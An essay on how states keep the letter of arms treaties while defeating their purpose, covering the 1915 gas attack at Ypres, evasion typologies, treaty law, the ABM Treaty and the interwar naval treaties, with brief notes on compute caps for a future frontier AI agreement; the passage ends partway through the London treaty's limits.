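# How states keep the letter of arms treaties while building around them, and what this means for agreements on frontier AI

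## Keeping the letter of a treaty and missing its purpose

Arms control treaties limit or ban certain weapons, or certain ways of using them. A state that finds a limit inconvenient can break it, openly or in secret, or it can obey the exact words and go on building, or fighting with, whatever they leave out. Governments have used such gaps for more than a century, and a treaty on the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems would give them the same opening. The letter of a treaty is what its operative articles literally require. Its purpose, also called its spirit, is the aim the treaty exists to serve, usually stated in the preamble.

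### Chlorine at Ypres

In July 1899 a peace conference at The Hague produced a declaration on gas. Its parties, which included Germany, agreed not to use projectiles "the sole object of which" was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases, according to the text in the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*. On 22 April 1915, near the Belgian town of Ypres, German soldiers opened 5,730 cylinders of chlorine along six kilometres of front and let the wind carry the gas into the opposing trenches. An estimate in Arms Control Law's *From irritant to tear-gas* puts the release at 150 to 168 metric tons. The number of dead is impossible to calculate, but Jones, in *Understanding chemical warfare in the First World War*, thinks it may lie between 800 and 1,400. Because the Germans released the gas from cylinders in their own trenches and fired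 no projectiles, the attack fell outside the declaration on a literal reading.

Lord Kitchener, the British war minister, still accused Germany by reading the projectile clause to the House of Lords, according to a newspaper report of the time (Papers Past, *Asphyxiating Gases*). His English version lacked the word "sole", as did the notice by which Britain had joined the declaration (FCDO, 1907). Three weeks later, a member of parliament asked whether any convention covered gas that did not come out of a projectile. Harold Tennant, a junior war minister, conceded that the actual terms covered only projectiles, but said the spreading of gas was "the object of the prohibition rather than the means" of spreading it (Hansard, 1915).

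Article 23(a) of the Hague regulations on land warfare fitted the facts better. It forbade armies "to employ poison or poisoned weapons", without specifying how the poison was delivered. The legal historian Miloš Vec (2017), in *Challenging the Laws of War by Technology, Blazing Nationalism and Militarism*, found that most jurists who commented on the article before the war were thinking of wells, rivers and food. After the war, German writers argued that gas was not "poison" and that neither Hague text had applied in that war. They also relied on the word "sole" in the gas declaration, since a shell that scattered fragments as well as gas had more than one object. The fairest reading is probably that the attack kept the letter of the gas declaration but broke the letter of the poison article.

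Germany, like its enemies, appealed to the purpose of the Hague agreement. In June 1915 the *Cologne Gazette* printed a semi-official defence of gas, which the Evening Post's *Defence of Use of Gas* (1915) relayed to readers in New Zealand. According to this defence, the "basic idea" of the agreement was to prevent unnecessary killing, and a drifting cloud gives men a chance to escape, whereas gas shells fall on men who cannot see them coming. The argument is self-serving, but it shows that a treaty's purpose can be as open to dispute as its wording.

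It is unclear whether the Germans chose cylinders to get round the declaration. Vec reports that no document records their motive and that the legal defences came afterwards. The Germans also had a practical reason to use cylinders. 1914-1918-online's *Gas warfare* reports that German shells filled with irritants failed against the British in October 1914 and against the Russians in January 1915, after which the army looked for a new method of delivery. The best evidence that the Germans considered the law is testimony from the 1920s by Fritz Haber, the chemist in charge of the gas programme, that the chief of staff had apparently reviewed the question himself and was convinced that gas was lawful.

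States could have used broader wording in 1899. A companion declaration of the same day, which the ICRC lists as *Declaration (IV,1)*, banned bombing from balloons for five years and also covered "other new methods of a similar nature". After the First World War, states stopped limiting their gas rules to projectiles. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 covers the use in war of poisonous gases and "all analogous liquids, materials or devices".

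### Four ways to answer a rule

Scholars of international relations had long had a category for states that try to comply with the law and fail, but none for states that keep its letter without serving its purpose. In *Evading international law* (2017), the political scientist Zoltán Búzás added one by asking whether a state's conduct keeps the letter of the law and whether it serves the law's purpose. He illustrates all four combinations of answers with the whaling convention of 1946.

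| | Serves the purpose | Defeats the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| **Keeps the letter** | Deep compliance: Australia respects the quotas, or stops whaling | Evasion: Japan hunts under permits for "scientific research" |
| **Breaks the letter** | Good-faith non-compliance: a storm cuts the radio, and ships hunt past the end of the season | Deep violation: the Soviet Union ignores quotas, size limits and closed seasons |

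By his definition, a state evades a treaty when it intentionally keeps the letter but not the purpose, in order to shrink an inconvenient obligation in a way that is at least arguably legal. Japan's research whaling shows how these three elements fit together. In 1982, member states of the whaling convention voted for a moratorium on commercial whaling, but Article VIII lets each state license whaling for research as it sees fit. Japan began whaling for research in 1987, right after the moratorium took effect. It killed more than 10,000 whales over two programmes, the second of which produced two peer-reviewed papers.

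Intent is the hard part of evasion to prove. Búzás accepts two kinds of evidence. One is conduct that makes little sense except as a way around a rule. For example, when the first Basel accord on bank capital put a cost on credit guarantees lasting more than a year, banks wrote 364-day guarantees and kept renewing them. The other is what officials say, as when a Japanese official said the aim was to ensure that whaling could "continue in some form or another". By this standard Ypres is a doubtful case of evasion, because the treaty's letter and purpose clearly differed but it is unclear whether Germany meant to exploit the difference.

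The typology also depends on someone deciding what a treaty's purpose is. The whaling convention has two purposes, conserving whales and developing the industry in an orderly way, and Búzás judges Japan against conservation because it had become the primary one. Japan could reply that it never agreed to that change. Arms treaties also often have several aims, such as saving money, avoiding surprise attack and slowing an arms race, and conduct that defeats one may leave the others intact.

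Evasion differs from secret violation, in which a state breaks the letter of a rule and hides it. France tried both on the European Union rule that lets citizens of member states live in other member states, whatever their ethnicity. In August 2010 a secret memo from the French interior ministry told the state's local officials to carry out at least one eviction, clearance or expulsion a week, "with priority being given to Roma". When the memo leaked, the European Commission threatened to take France to court. France then dropped every mention of Roma and relied on paying people to leave "voluntarily", at 300 euros per adult and 100 per child. Most of those who took the money were Romanian or Bulgarian, and France's own equality body said the overwhelming majority of the people the scheme targeted were Roma. The Commission suspended its action. Secret violation ends, or at least has consequences,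 when someone exposes it. Evasion can be done in the open, so better detection alone does little to stop it.

A hedging state keeps a forbidden capability within reach, as insurance, without acquiring it. For example, a country that enriches uranium for power stations could use the same plants to make material for a bomb. Its breakout time is how long it would need to go from permitted activity to the forbidden capability. Hedging differs from evasion because an evader already has, under another description, essentially what the treaty was meant to prevent. When breakout time falls to days, that difference becomes small.

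### Good faith, object and purpose

Three articles of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties bear on evasion. The convention uses the phrase "object and purpose" for a treaty's purpose but does not define it.

Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. Under Article 26, the parties to a treaty in force must perform it in good faith. Article 31 requires a treaty to be interpreted according to the "ordinary meaning" of its terms in context and "in the light of its object and purpose". Purpose therefore helps a reader choose between meanings that the words can bear, but it is much harder to use purpose to read "projectile" as including a gas cylinder.

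Article 18 of the Vienna Convention explicitly bans defeating a treaty's purpose before the treaty fully binds anyone, but Article 26, which applies once it does, contains no explicit ban. The omission was deliberate. Salmon's commentary on Article 26, *1969 Vienna Convention* (2011), traces the drafting. Humphrey Waldock, who prepared the text for the International Law Commission (the United Nations body that drafts such conventions), had proposed a sentence forbidding parties any act meant to stop a treaty from being carried out "or otherwise to frustrate its objects". The Commission thought this was implicit in good faith and left it out. Finland and Turkey asked for it to be restored, without success.

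It is still uncertain how much the duty of good faith adds to a treaty's wording. In 1997 the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, ruled on a treaty between Hungary and Slovakia about dams on the Danube. It held that under Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the treaty's purpose and the parties' intentions "should prevail over its literal application". But in 1988, in a case between Nicaragua and Honduras, the same court had held that good faith does not by itself create an obligation where none would otherwise exist. Both a government accused of evasion and its accuser can therefore cite the court.

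When one major power accuses another of defeating a treaty's purpose, there is seldom a court that can decide the case. Shaw's textbook *International Law* notes that no proper system of courts has comprehensive and compulsory jurisdiction. Under Article 36 of the statute of the International Court of Justice, states choose whether to accept the Court's jurisdiction over the interpretation of treaties (see the commentary in Tomuschat 2019). Of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, only Britain has a standing declaration accepting it. A state can also narrow its acceptance after losing a case. Japan had accepted the Court's jurisdiction when Australia sued it over whaling. In 2014 the Court read Article VIII of the whaling convention in light of the convention's purpose and ordered Japan to stop the programme. In October 2015 Japan excluded whaling disputes from the jurisdiction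 it accepts.

Nuclear disarmament is the plainest example. Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, commits its parties to negotiate on disarmament. The International Court of Justice has unanimously said that they must pursue these talks in good faith and conclude them. *Good Faith*, from the Lawyers Committee on Nuclear Policy, sets out an argument that this duty also rules out acts incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. In 2014 the Marshall Islands sued all nine nuclear-armed states for failing in that duty. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the Court's jurisdiction, so only their cases went ahead. The Court dismissed those in 2016, finding that no legal dispute had existed when they began.

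In practice, each great power interprets its own obligations, and the others respond with protest, pressure or imitation. In September 1915, for example, the British imitated the Germans by releasing chlorine from cylinders at Loos.

### The working parts of an arms treaty

No court is likely to repair a badly worded limit between such powers, so much depends on how the parties design it. An arms treaty has up to six working parts, including the item it restricts, the unit in which the parties count that item, and the threshold at which the restriction begins or ends. The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, a forerunner of the gas declaration, used all three when states renounced explosive or inflammable projectiles weighing less than 400 grams. Its purpose was to spare soldiers useless suffering, but a 401-gram projectile that caused the same suffering would have kept the letter of the declaration.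 Whatever the item and unit leave out remains unrestricted, and a state that moves money and effort there is practising substitution.

The fourth part is the list of permitted purposes, such as defence or research, for which a treaty allows otherwise forbidden activity. Research whaling was one. The word "sole" in the gas declaration had a similar effect, because Germany read it as allowing any shell with a second function. Some treaties instead ban items by intended use rather than by type. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 does this through a general-purpose criterion, under which any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose.

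Verification, how parties check each other's compliance, comes fifth, and exit, the terms for leaving, comes last. The 1899 declaration had no verification. It restricted only use, so any party could lawfully develop and stockpile gas. A party could leave on a year's notice, and the promise lapsed for everyone in a war once a state outside the declaration joined either side.

An agreement on AI would need the same parts. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a system on large amounts of data, and a compute cap forbids training runs that exceed a set amount of it. The item is the training run, the unit is the FLOP, and the threshold is a number such as 10²⁵, above which the European Union's AI Act already places extra duties on developers. The cap does not cover algorithmic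 efficiency, which is how much capability a given amount of training compute yields.

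## Why a government prefers formal compliance to open violation

A government that finds a treaty limit inconvenient can comply fully, evade the limit, violate it secretly or openly, or withdraw. Open violation seldom benefits it. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) argues that if the Soviet Union had built a nationwide missile defence with no treaty against it, the United States would have responded with a defence of its own or some other suitable step. Building the same defence in breach of a treaty would have set off "a hostile reaction across the board" and endangered cooperation for a long time. Open violation benefits a government mainly when nobody is prepared to respond. When Hitler disavowed the Treaty of Versailles's limits on the German military in 1935, the Allies objected but did nothing else (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018, *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*).

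### The price of each option

Suppose a government must give up a capability it values at G to obey both the letter and the purpose of a treaty. Full compliance then has a payoff of zero, which is the baseline for comparing the government's other options.

| Option | Gain | Chance of detection | Penalty | Cost to reputation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | None | Nothing to detect | None | None | 0 |
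| Evasion | A share s of G, depending on what the wording leaves open | High, but it matters little | Rarely any, since the conduct is arguably legal | Protest, which counts with lawyers' fees and second-best designs as the cost w | sG − w |
| Secret violation | All of G, less the cost h of hiding it | p | Sanctions or retaliation | Heavy if exposed; together with the penalty, F | G − h − pF |
| Withdrawal | All of G | Public by definition | Rivals are free to arm too | Blame for ending the treaty; together with the rivals' arming, L | G − L |

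A government that evades loses (1 − s)G + w compared with having the whole capability and losing nothing. Evasion is its best option when this loss is smaller than both the expected loss from cheating, h + pF, and the loss from leaving, L, and when sG is larger than w. The three conditions under which Búzás expects evasion fit this rule. A wide gap between letter and purpose raises s, legal skill lowers w, and heavy losses from the alternatives mean that h + pF and L are high.

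Invented numbers show how the best choice shifts. If G is 10, s 0.7, w 1, h 1, p 0.5, F 8 and L 6, evasion is worth 6, secret violation 5 and withdrawal 4. If the chance of detection drops to 0.2, secret violation becomes the best choice, worth 7.4. If G is only 1, every alternative to full compliance has a negative payoff. If G doubles to 20 and the chance of detection is 0.7, withdrawal is the best choice, worth 14, compared with 13.4 for secret violation and 13 for evasion. Evasion therefore suits middling stakes. When a government badly wants the forbidden capability, the part it cannot get through a loophole is too valuable to give up.

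The history of the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 includes violation, attempted evasion and withdrawal. The treaty was meant to stop the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against missiles. It required early-warning radars to stand on the edge of each country's territory and face outward. In 1983 the United States discovered that the Soviets were building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border and facing the wrong way. The Soviet government said it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty did not restrict. According to Koch and colleagues, the Soviets knew that the Americans would probably find the radar (a high p in the table) but expected a response they could live with (a low F). They misjudged F, because two American administrations insisted for six years that the radar must go.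 In 1989 the Soviet government admitted the breach and agreed to destroy the radar.

In the same decade, the Reagan administration wanted to test a space-based missile defence, which the treaty's usual reading did not allow, so it proposed a "broad interpretation" that did. Chayes and Chayes think it preferred to reinterpret the treaty because leaving would have done it more political harm at home. By the late 1990s the case for leaving had grown stronger. Many American conservatives believed that the technology was ready for serious testing, and the smaller missile arsenals of states such as North Korea gave them a new reason to want missile defence. The Clinton administration tried to amend the treaty, but Russia refused. In December 2001 the Bush administration announced that it would withdraw.

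Koch and colleagues studied the Krasnoyarsk radar, German violations of the Versailles limits, Iraq's defiance of UN disarmament resolutions and North Korea's nuclear programme. In the German, Iraqi and North Korean cases, the violator generally cared far more about breaking the rules than the other side cared about enforcing them. Koch and colleagues also found that governments are more likely to break agreements they accepted under duress. All four cases are violations, which they acknowledge could skew the sample, so the cases cannot show how often governments in a similar position complied.

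It is harder to say whether the type of government decides the choice. Koch and colleagues conclude that authoritarian regimes are more prone to break agreements, though Germany was a democracy for most of the period they cover. Búzás suspects that the typical evader is a democracy with plenty of lawyers and at least a superficial respect for the rule of law. Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, argues that the United States follows treaties to the letter and holds back even programmes that would offend their "spirit", while its adversaries ignore treaties that become inconvenient. Her study is openly sceptical of arms control and comes from the National Institute for Public Policy, the same think tank as Koch and colleagues' study. The United States has kept to the terms of the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests even though its Senate rejected the treaty, which supports her view.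 But her account does not fit the Reagan administration's broad interpretation of the ABM Treaty. It also does not fit the opaque shelters that the United States put over missile silos in the 1970s, despite having promised not to obstruct Soviet monitoring through deliberate concealment.

### Do states comply because treaties require little?

The comparison of payoffs applies only if governments calculate, and Chayes and Chayes doubt that they usually do. They assume instead that states tend to keep their treaties, for three reasons. Officials have too little time to reconsider every commitment, so they follow the existing rule. States negotiate treaties to suit their interests. And governments feel obliged to keep agreements, which would explain why they draft them so carefully. Chayes and Chayes concede that nobody can prove this tendency with statistics, because it is unclear how to weigh,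 for example, Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

Chayes and Chayes attribute most apparent breaches to ambiguous wording, a state's limited capacity to do what it promised, or the time that large changes take. Capacity matters when a government must control thousands of polluting factories, but much less in arms control, where the typical duty is to refrain from something. Any state, however poor, can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. (Dismantling weapons does take capacity, as the Soviet Union's successor states found.) That leaves ambiguity as the main explanation for disputes over arms treaties, and Chayes and Chayes do not think more detail reliably fixes it, because a long list of forbidden items invites the argument that anything missing from it is allowed.

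Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states mostly comply with treaties, but think we may learn little from this. They imagine a school board member who compares orchestras in two districts, one of which has cut its rehearsals by 75 percent. Both orchestras make few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless, without noticing that the orchestra with fewer rehearsals now plays easier music. Similarly, governments may choose treaties that they can keep without effort. The important measure is a treaty's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

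Deeper treaties need stronger punishment, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of cooperation. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with two states whose tariffs stand at 100 percent. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent will hold if each state expects cheating to bring two periods of renewed high tariffs. A cut of more than about 37 percent will not hold even under the threat of permanent retaliation. Their example of a shallow arms agreement is SALT, the 1970s American-Soviet limits on long-range nuclear missiles, which largely matched what both sides already planned to build.

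If ambiguity is the main problem, compliance problems should occur mostly where the text is vague, and clarifying it should reduce them. If the temptation to cheat is the main problem, states should also break clear rules when those rules are costly. The record partly supports both accounts. Chayes and Chayes report that, apart from the Krasnoyarsk radar, the Soviet violations that Washington alleged each year were debatable. But the rule on radars was clear enough that the Soviet government eventually admitted breaking it. The naval treaty of 1922 set limits in tons, and Downs and colleagues point out that several parties still built ships over their permitted or announced size, which neither vague wording nor a lack of capacity can explain.

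Oil tankers are a cleaner test, because the rule changed while the industry stayed the same. From 1954 to 1978 an international agreement limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, and discharges were three to thirty times the legal limit. Governments then began to require separate tanks for ballast water. The tanks cost money and took up cargo space, yet compliance was almost perfect. An inspector can see whether a tanker has the tanks, which supports the emphasis that Chayes and Chayes place on transparency. Port authorities could also detain a ship without the right certificate, at a cost of some $20,000 a day, which supports the emphasis that Downs and colleagues place on punishment. Because visibility and punishment were introduced together, we can't tell from this case which mattered more.

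Treaties from the end of the Cold War are a problem for Downs and colleagues' theory. START, for example, cut the strategic missiles and bombers it covered by about 30 percent and their warheads by 40 percent, with little provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet political system was collapsing, so similar cuts might have happened without the treaty. That may be true, but if any deep treaty that holds can be explained by a change in what the parties wanted, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the theory.

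The two accounts fit together fairly well in explaining evasion. A government has no reason to get round a limit that permits everything it planned, so the motive comes from the treaty's depth, and ambiguous or narrow wording provides the opportunity. A loophole also weakens the punishment that Downs and colleagues rely on, because the other parties must first agree that there is something to punish.

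### The argument inside the government

Arguments inside a government continue after it signs a treaty. In the United States, arms control negotiations normally involve the White House security staff, the State and Defense Departments, the military chiefs and the intelligence service, among others, and some of them will dislike the result. Once the treaty is in force, Chayes and Chayes write, its opponents usually argue over what its words mean, because anyone who proposes breaking it outright faces "a heavy burden of persuasion". I think this is the most convincing explanation of why people dissatisfied with a treaty so often stay within the law. An official who wants more weapons is far more likely to win by arguing for a permissive reading of the text than by proposing to violate it.

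Legal advisers do much of the work of keeping a programme formally compliant, and their advice both restrains the programme and protects it. Congress made the Reagan administration keep its missile defence tests within the ABM Treaty's traditional reading, which banned the testing of ABM "components". The Pentagon set up a special legal unit to check each proposed test against internal rules. The unit approved tests of devices that could not have worked as components, usually because their power was too low or because of another design feature that outsiders might not have been able to see. Chayes and Chayes say that the unit applied its rules conscientiously. But the rules were secret, no Soviet lawyer had approved them, and the United States would probably not have accepted Soviet tests on the same terms.

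Armed services have their own reasons to preserve what a treaty limits. In the 1920s the German military tried to break, evade or weaken the Versailles limits, and it organised its remaining forces as a base for later expansion. Koch and colleagues describe the politicians as either sympathetic or too weak to resist. Arms manufacturers and shipyards want new orders to replace the ones a treaty cancels.

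Leaders may also want room to give way to such pressure. Downs and colleagues describe this in trade, where politicians expect that an industry will someday offer them more for protection than they will lose with voters by granting it. They therefore agree on penalties high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough that they can cheat when they need to. The same reasoning could apply to arms treaties, although the trade evidence does not show that it does.

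### The gap as part of the bargain

*The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) gives reasons to think that negotiators sometimes create the gap between a treaty's letter and its purpose deliberately. Maurer distinguishes three aims of arms control: disarmament, stability and advantage. A government that seeks advantage uses a treaty to slow a rival down or to move the competition to an area where it expects to do better, and it may drop out when the treaty is no longer useful.

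His main case is the ABM Treaty. In 1969 Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, wanted to build missile defences at 12 sites. The Senate split 50-50 on funding the first phase, and the vice president broke the tie. Laird and Packard concluded that Congress would not pay for the full system soon, so they supported a treaty that would limit the Soviets to two sites, the number Congress had authorised. When Congress later seemed willing to fund four sites, the Pentagon asked for a treaty allowing four American sites and one Soviet site. The Soviets insisted on equal numbers, and the final treaty allowed each side two.

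The Pentagon got much of what it wanted from the ABM Treaty. The treaty allowed testing at specified ranges and did not ban research that stopped short of testing. It also let either party leave if its "supreme interests" were at stake, a clause that the Soviet delegates and the American supporters of a lasting ban considered unnecessary. Those supporters got immediate limits, while the Pentagon could develop better technology and wait for a friendlier Congress. Maurer therefore sees the US withdrawal announced in 2001 as the natural result of the original compromise.

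This complicates any accusation of bad faith. The Soviet Union signed a text that openly allowed research and withdrawal, so using either was not in itself evasion. The Reagan administration's broad interpretation is more doubtful, because it allowed testing that the text did not plainly permit. It is less clear whether Soviet negotiators understood that some of their counterparts regarded the treaty as temporary. Maurer works mainly from American records and notes that Soviet ones are scarce. A gap in a treaty is fairly called part of the bargain if both sides knew about it and got something in return, but it looks more like a trap if only one side knew.

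### What a state recovers by moving its money

The value of a gap depends on how well the unrestricted weapons can replace the restricted ones. In a simple model, a state spends 100 on battleships (b) and cruisers (c) and values the resulting fleet at 10√b + 8√c. The square roots mean that each additional unit of money spent on either type adds less value than the one before.

Without a treaty, the state divides its money between battleships (b) and the other arm (c) so that the last unit spent adds the same value in each. That happens when 5/√b = 4/√c, so c = 0.64b. A treaty then caps spending on battleships at 20.

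| | Battleships | Cruisers | Value of the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 61 | 39 | 128 |
| Cap, with the money moved to cruisers | 20 | 80 | 116 |
| Cap, with the money not moved | 20 | 39 | 95 |

The cap cuts spending on battleships by two thirds, but a state that moves the money to cruisers loses only 9 percent of the fleet's value. Moving the money recovers about 22 of the 33 points of value that the state would otherwise lose, or roughly 65 percent. This share is s in the comparison of the four options. A worse substitute lowers s, to about 43 percent if cruisers were worth only 4√c.

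Under the cap, the state spends 20 on battleships and 80 on cruisers. One more unit of money would add 1.12 to the fleet's value if the state could spend it on battleships, but only 0.45 on cruisers. The cap therefore also gives the state a strong reason to design cruisers that do a battleship's work, or to understate the size of its battleships.

The model assumes that the navy keeps its whole budget. Before the treaty, the last unit of money added 0.64 whether it went to battleships or cruisers. If the government had set the budget sensibly, that unit would have been worth about as much in schools or tax cuts. Each unit moved to cruisers adds less than 0.64, so a finance ministry would rather take the money back. In this model, the state substitutes only if the navy can hold on to its budget. The formula leaves out an effect that gives real navies a better argument for keeping the money.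 Cruisers can take over some of the work of the missing battleships, so they become more valuable once the cap applies.

If two states face the same cap on battleships and only one moves its money into cruisers, its fleet is worth 116 and the other's 95. Each therefore has a reason to move its money whatever the other does, and both may end up in a cruiser race that saves neither any money. In that case the treaty has failed if its aim was to save money, but it has largely succeeded if its aim was to reduce the number of battleships because they were especially dangerous.

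Finally, the model holds technology constant, but a state that spends twice as much on cruisers will probably get better at building them. If experience raised the value of cruisers from 8√c to about 9.3√c, the capped fleet would be worth as much as the fleet was before the treaty.

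## The naval treaties and the ships they left unlimited

The model of battleships and cruisers simplifies a real bargain. In November 1921 delegates from the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy met in Washington to head off a race to build capital ships, meaning battleships and the faster, usually more thinly armoured battlecruisers. None of the five countries could comfortably afford the race. Japan planned to build eight of each type, but Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, quotes the navy minister behind that plan, Katō Tomosaburō, as seeing "no chance" of building the fleet and wanting to scrap it. The British Admiralty could not afford to continue, "nor could it afford to stop if others went on", according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Treaty Cruisers* (1931).

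The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the conference by naming the ships each navy should give up. The United States, Britain and Japan agreed to scrap or cancel 66 capital ships, according to *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition* (Maurer and Maurer, 2023).

### The limits of 1922

The five governments signed the Washington treaty on 6 February 1922. The aims stated in its preamble were to help maintain the general peace and "to reduce the burdens of competition in armament". The main limits are listed below in tons of 2,240 pounds, from the text in the Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922).

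| | US and British Empire, each | Japan | France and Italy, each | Largest ship | Largest gun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 525,000 | 315,000 | 175,000 | 35,000 | 16-inch |
| Aircraft carriers | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60,000 | 27,000 (33,000 for up to two) | 8-inch |
| All other warships | No limit | No limit | No limit | 10,000 | 8-inch |

The parties also agreed to begin no new capital ships for ten years, with a few exceptions such as two new British battleships.

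The last row of the table was a compromise. Hughes had wanted to hold smaller warships to the same ratios as capital ships. Britain, which had sea routes to protect worldwide, asked for 450,000 tons of cruisers and offered the Americans 300,000 and the Japanese 250,000. A cruiser is a fast, medium-sized warship that scouts for the fleet and protects or raids merchant shipping. Britain also wanted to abolish submarines, but France demanded 90,000 tons of them. The delegates gave up on totals for these ships and accepted a British proposal to limit only the size of each one. The limit of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns let Britain keep the large cruisers it was already building. Every government knew that the totals were missing, so the gap was an agreed part of the bargain.

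### Cruisers and submarines

Before the conference, naval designers were moving towards light cruisers with 6-inch guns, and the U.S. Naval Institute essay argues that nothing in the war had justified a larger type for European navies. Once the treaty set the maximum at 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, every major navy wanted cruisers built to those limits, which became known as treaty cruisers. According to the essay, admirals felt they needed these ships because they were the most powerful allowed in their class and "because others have them".

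British ministers regularly gave Parliament counts of foreign warships. Hansard (1925) records the number of cruisers and submarines each power had laid down since the 1918 Armistice, and Hansard (1937) gives the later total of 8-inch cruisers.

| | Cruisers laid down, November 1918 to April 1925 | Submarines laid down, same period | 8-inch cruisers complete or building, February 1937 |
|---|---|---|---|
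| British Empire | 5 | 2 | 15 |
| United States | 10 | 33 | 18 |
| Japan | 19 | 45 | 12 |
| France | 5 | 23 | 7 |
| Italy | 2 | 4 | 7 |

The first two columns include ships begun before the treaty, probably including all ten American cruisers. A London correspondent's 1924 tally, in Papers Past's *Naval Power*, leaves out the earlier ships. Since January 1922 Japan had begun or ordered 11 cruisers, 24 destroyers and 22 submarines, totaling 145,406 tons, while Britain had begun one minelaying cruiser and the United States three submarines.

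Japan was complaining at the time that a proposed British dock at Singapore infringed the spirit of the treaty, a complaint the correspondent thought "rather grotesque". The dock complied with the letter of the treaty, which froze British bases in the Pacific only east of 110 degrees east. Singapore lies west of that line.

Not all of Japan's building was substitution, because some of it was under way before the treaty took effect. In 1922 American naval intelligence counted 140 unrestricted ships in the Japanese programme, totalling more than 200,000 tons. Maritime History of the Great Lakes' *Japan Building Unrestricted Warships* gives that figure alongside 52 ships for the United States, 33 for France, 24 for Italy and eight for Britain. The treaty cruiser is better evidence of substitution, since the limit produced the design.

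The other navies soon followed Japan. In 1925 a newspaper in Papers Past predicted a new race "with cruisers taking the place of battleships" and put the price of each new British cruiser at about £3 million. In November 1928, according to Hansard (1928), the British Empire had seven 10,000-ton cruisers complete and six under construction. The United States had none complete and eight under construction, and the Senate was considering a bill for 15 more.

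The speed of each response depended on money, as the substitution model predicts. Japan's navy kept enough of its budget to build quickly, while the American navy had to ask Congress for funds, and Congress preferred to save. Hoffman, a US Marine Corps officer and history instructor who defended the treaties in 1991, reports that by 1927 Japan had 214,000 tons of modern cruisers in service or under construction, against 155,000 for the United States.

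It is less clear how well a cruiser could replace a battleship. Costlow cites the naval historian Sadao Asada, who found that the Japanese navy intended its heavy cruisers to be "substitutes" for battleships and that these cruisers were faster and more heavily gunned than American ones. The U.S. Naval Institute essay, however, describes the treaty cruiser as a hybrid that could neither catch a 33-knot light cruiser nor survive against a line of battleships. If the essay is right, navies that moved their money into cruisers recovered much less of the lost value than the cruisers' tonnage suggests.

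The only limit on submarines was the one that applied to every smaller warship. Under that limit, France built the *Surcouf*, a 2,880-ton submarine with 8-inch guns, the same size as a treaty cruiser's guns.

### Building to the definition

Navies could also stay within a limited category and design ships around the way the treaty measured them.

The treaties measured ships by "standard displacement", the weight of a ship ready for war, with its crew, guns, ammunition and stores, but without fuel or reserve boiler water. It made sense to leave out fuel because American ships had to cross the Pacific, whereas Italian ships could stay in the Mediterranean. Counting fuel would have left an American ship with less weight for guns and armour. Naval Gazing (2018) calls the measure a useful compromise, although no ship was ever in the condition it describes.

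The designers of the two new British battleships, *Nelson* and *Rodney*, used this definition to strengthen the ships' protection without adding to their tonnage. Liquid in the side of a hull absorbs the shock of a torpedo, but it is heavy. The designers made the water in the protection available to the boilers, so it counted as reserve feed water. This did little harm to the purpose of the treaty, since it made the ships harder to sink without giving them bigger guns.

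The American case depended on a more doubtful reading. Article IX let each party convert two capital ships that it would otherwise have scrapped into carriers of up to 33,000 tons. The United States chose two unfinished battlecruisers, *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, but the conversions came out at nearly 36,000 tons each. Halving the engine power would have saved the weight but made the ships about seven knots slower, and the navy refused. It relied instead on a rule about rebuilding ships, which let a party add up to 3,000 tons to "existing tonnage" for protection against air and submarine attack. The rule was apparently meant for refitting ships in mid-life, but the Americans applied it to ships they had not yet finished.

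The word "reconstructed" in this rule can perhaps cover turning a half-built battlecruiser into a carrier. But the rule applies to "retained" ships, and it is harder to see how an unfinished hull could count as one. Hoffman, who is otherwise sympathetic to the treaties, lists the two carriers as an example of the United States bending the rules to its own benefit. No other government challenged the American reading.

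The treaty defined an aircraft carrier as a warship of more than 10,000 tons "designed for the specific and exclusive purpose of carrying aircraft", so a lighter carrier did not count against Japan's 81,000-ton limit. Japan laid down the carrier *Ryūjō* in 1929 to fit under the 10,000-ton threshold. In Búzás's terms this is nearly pure evasion, since Japan kept to the letter of the definition and the ship's design makes little sense except as a way around the limit.

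The small hull made *Ryūjō* a worse ship. Design flaws forced the Japanese navy to modify it several times to make it stable and seaworthy (Somogyi and Blanton, 2022, *The Washington Naval Treaty*). It later grew past 10,000 tons anyway.

### What the London treaty closed

Governments could see where the money was going, and in 1927 they tried to limit cruisers, destroyers and submarines at a conference in Geneva. France and Italy stayed away, and the others could not agree on how to divide the tonnage. A second attempt succeeded in London in April 1930. The treaty, reproduced by NavWeaps as *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, sets these ceilings, in tons, for the end of 1936.

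| | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches | 180,000 (18 ships) | 146,800 (15 ships) | 108,400 (12 ships) |
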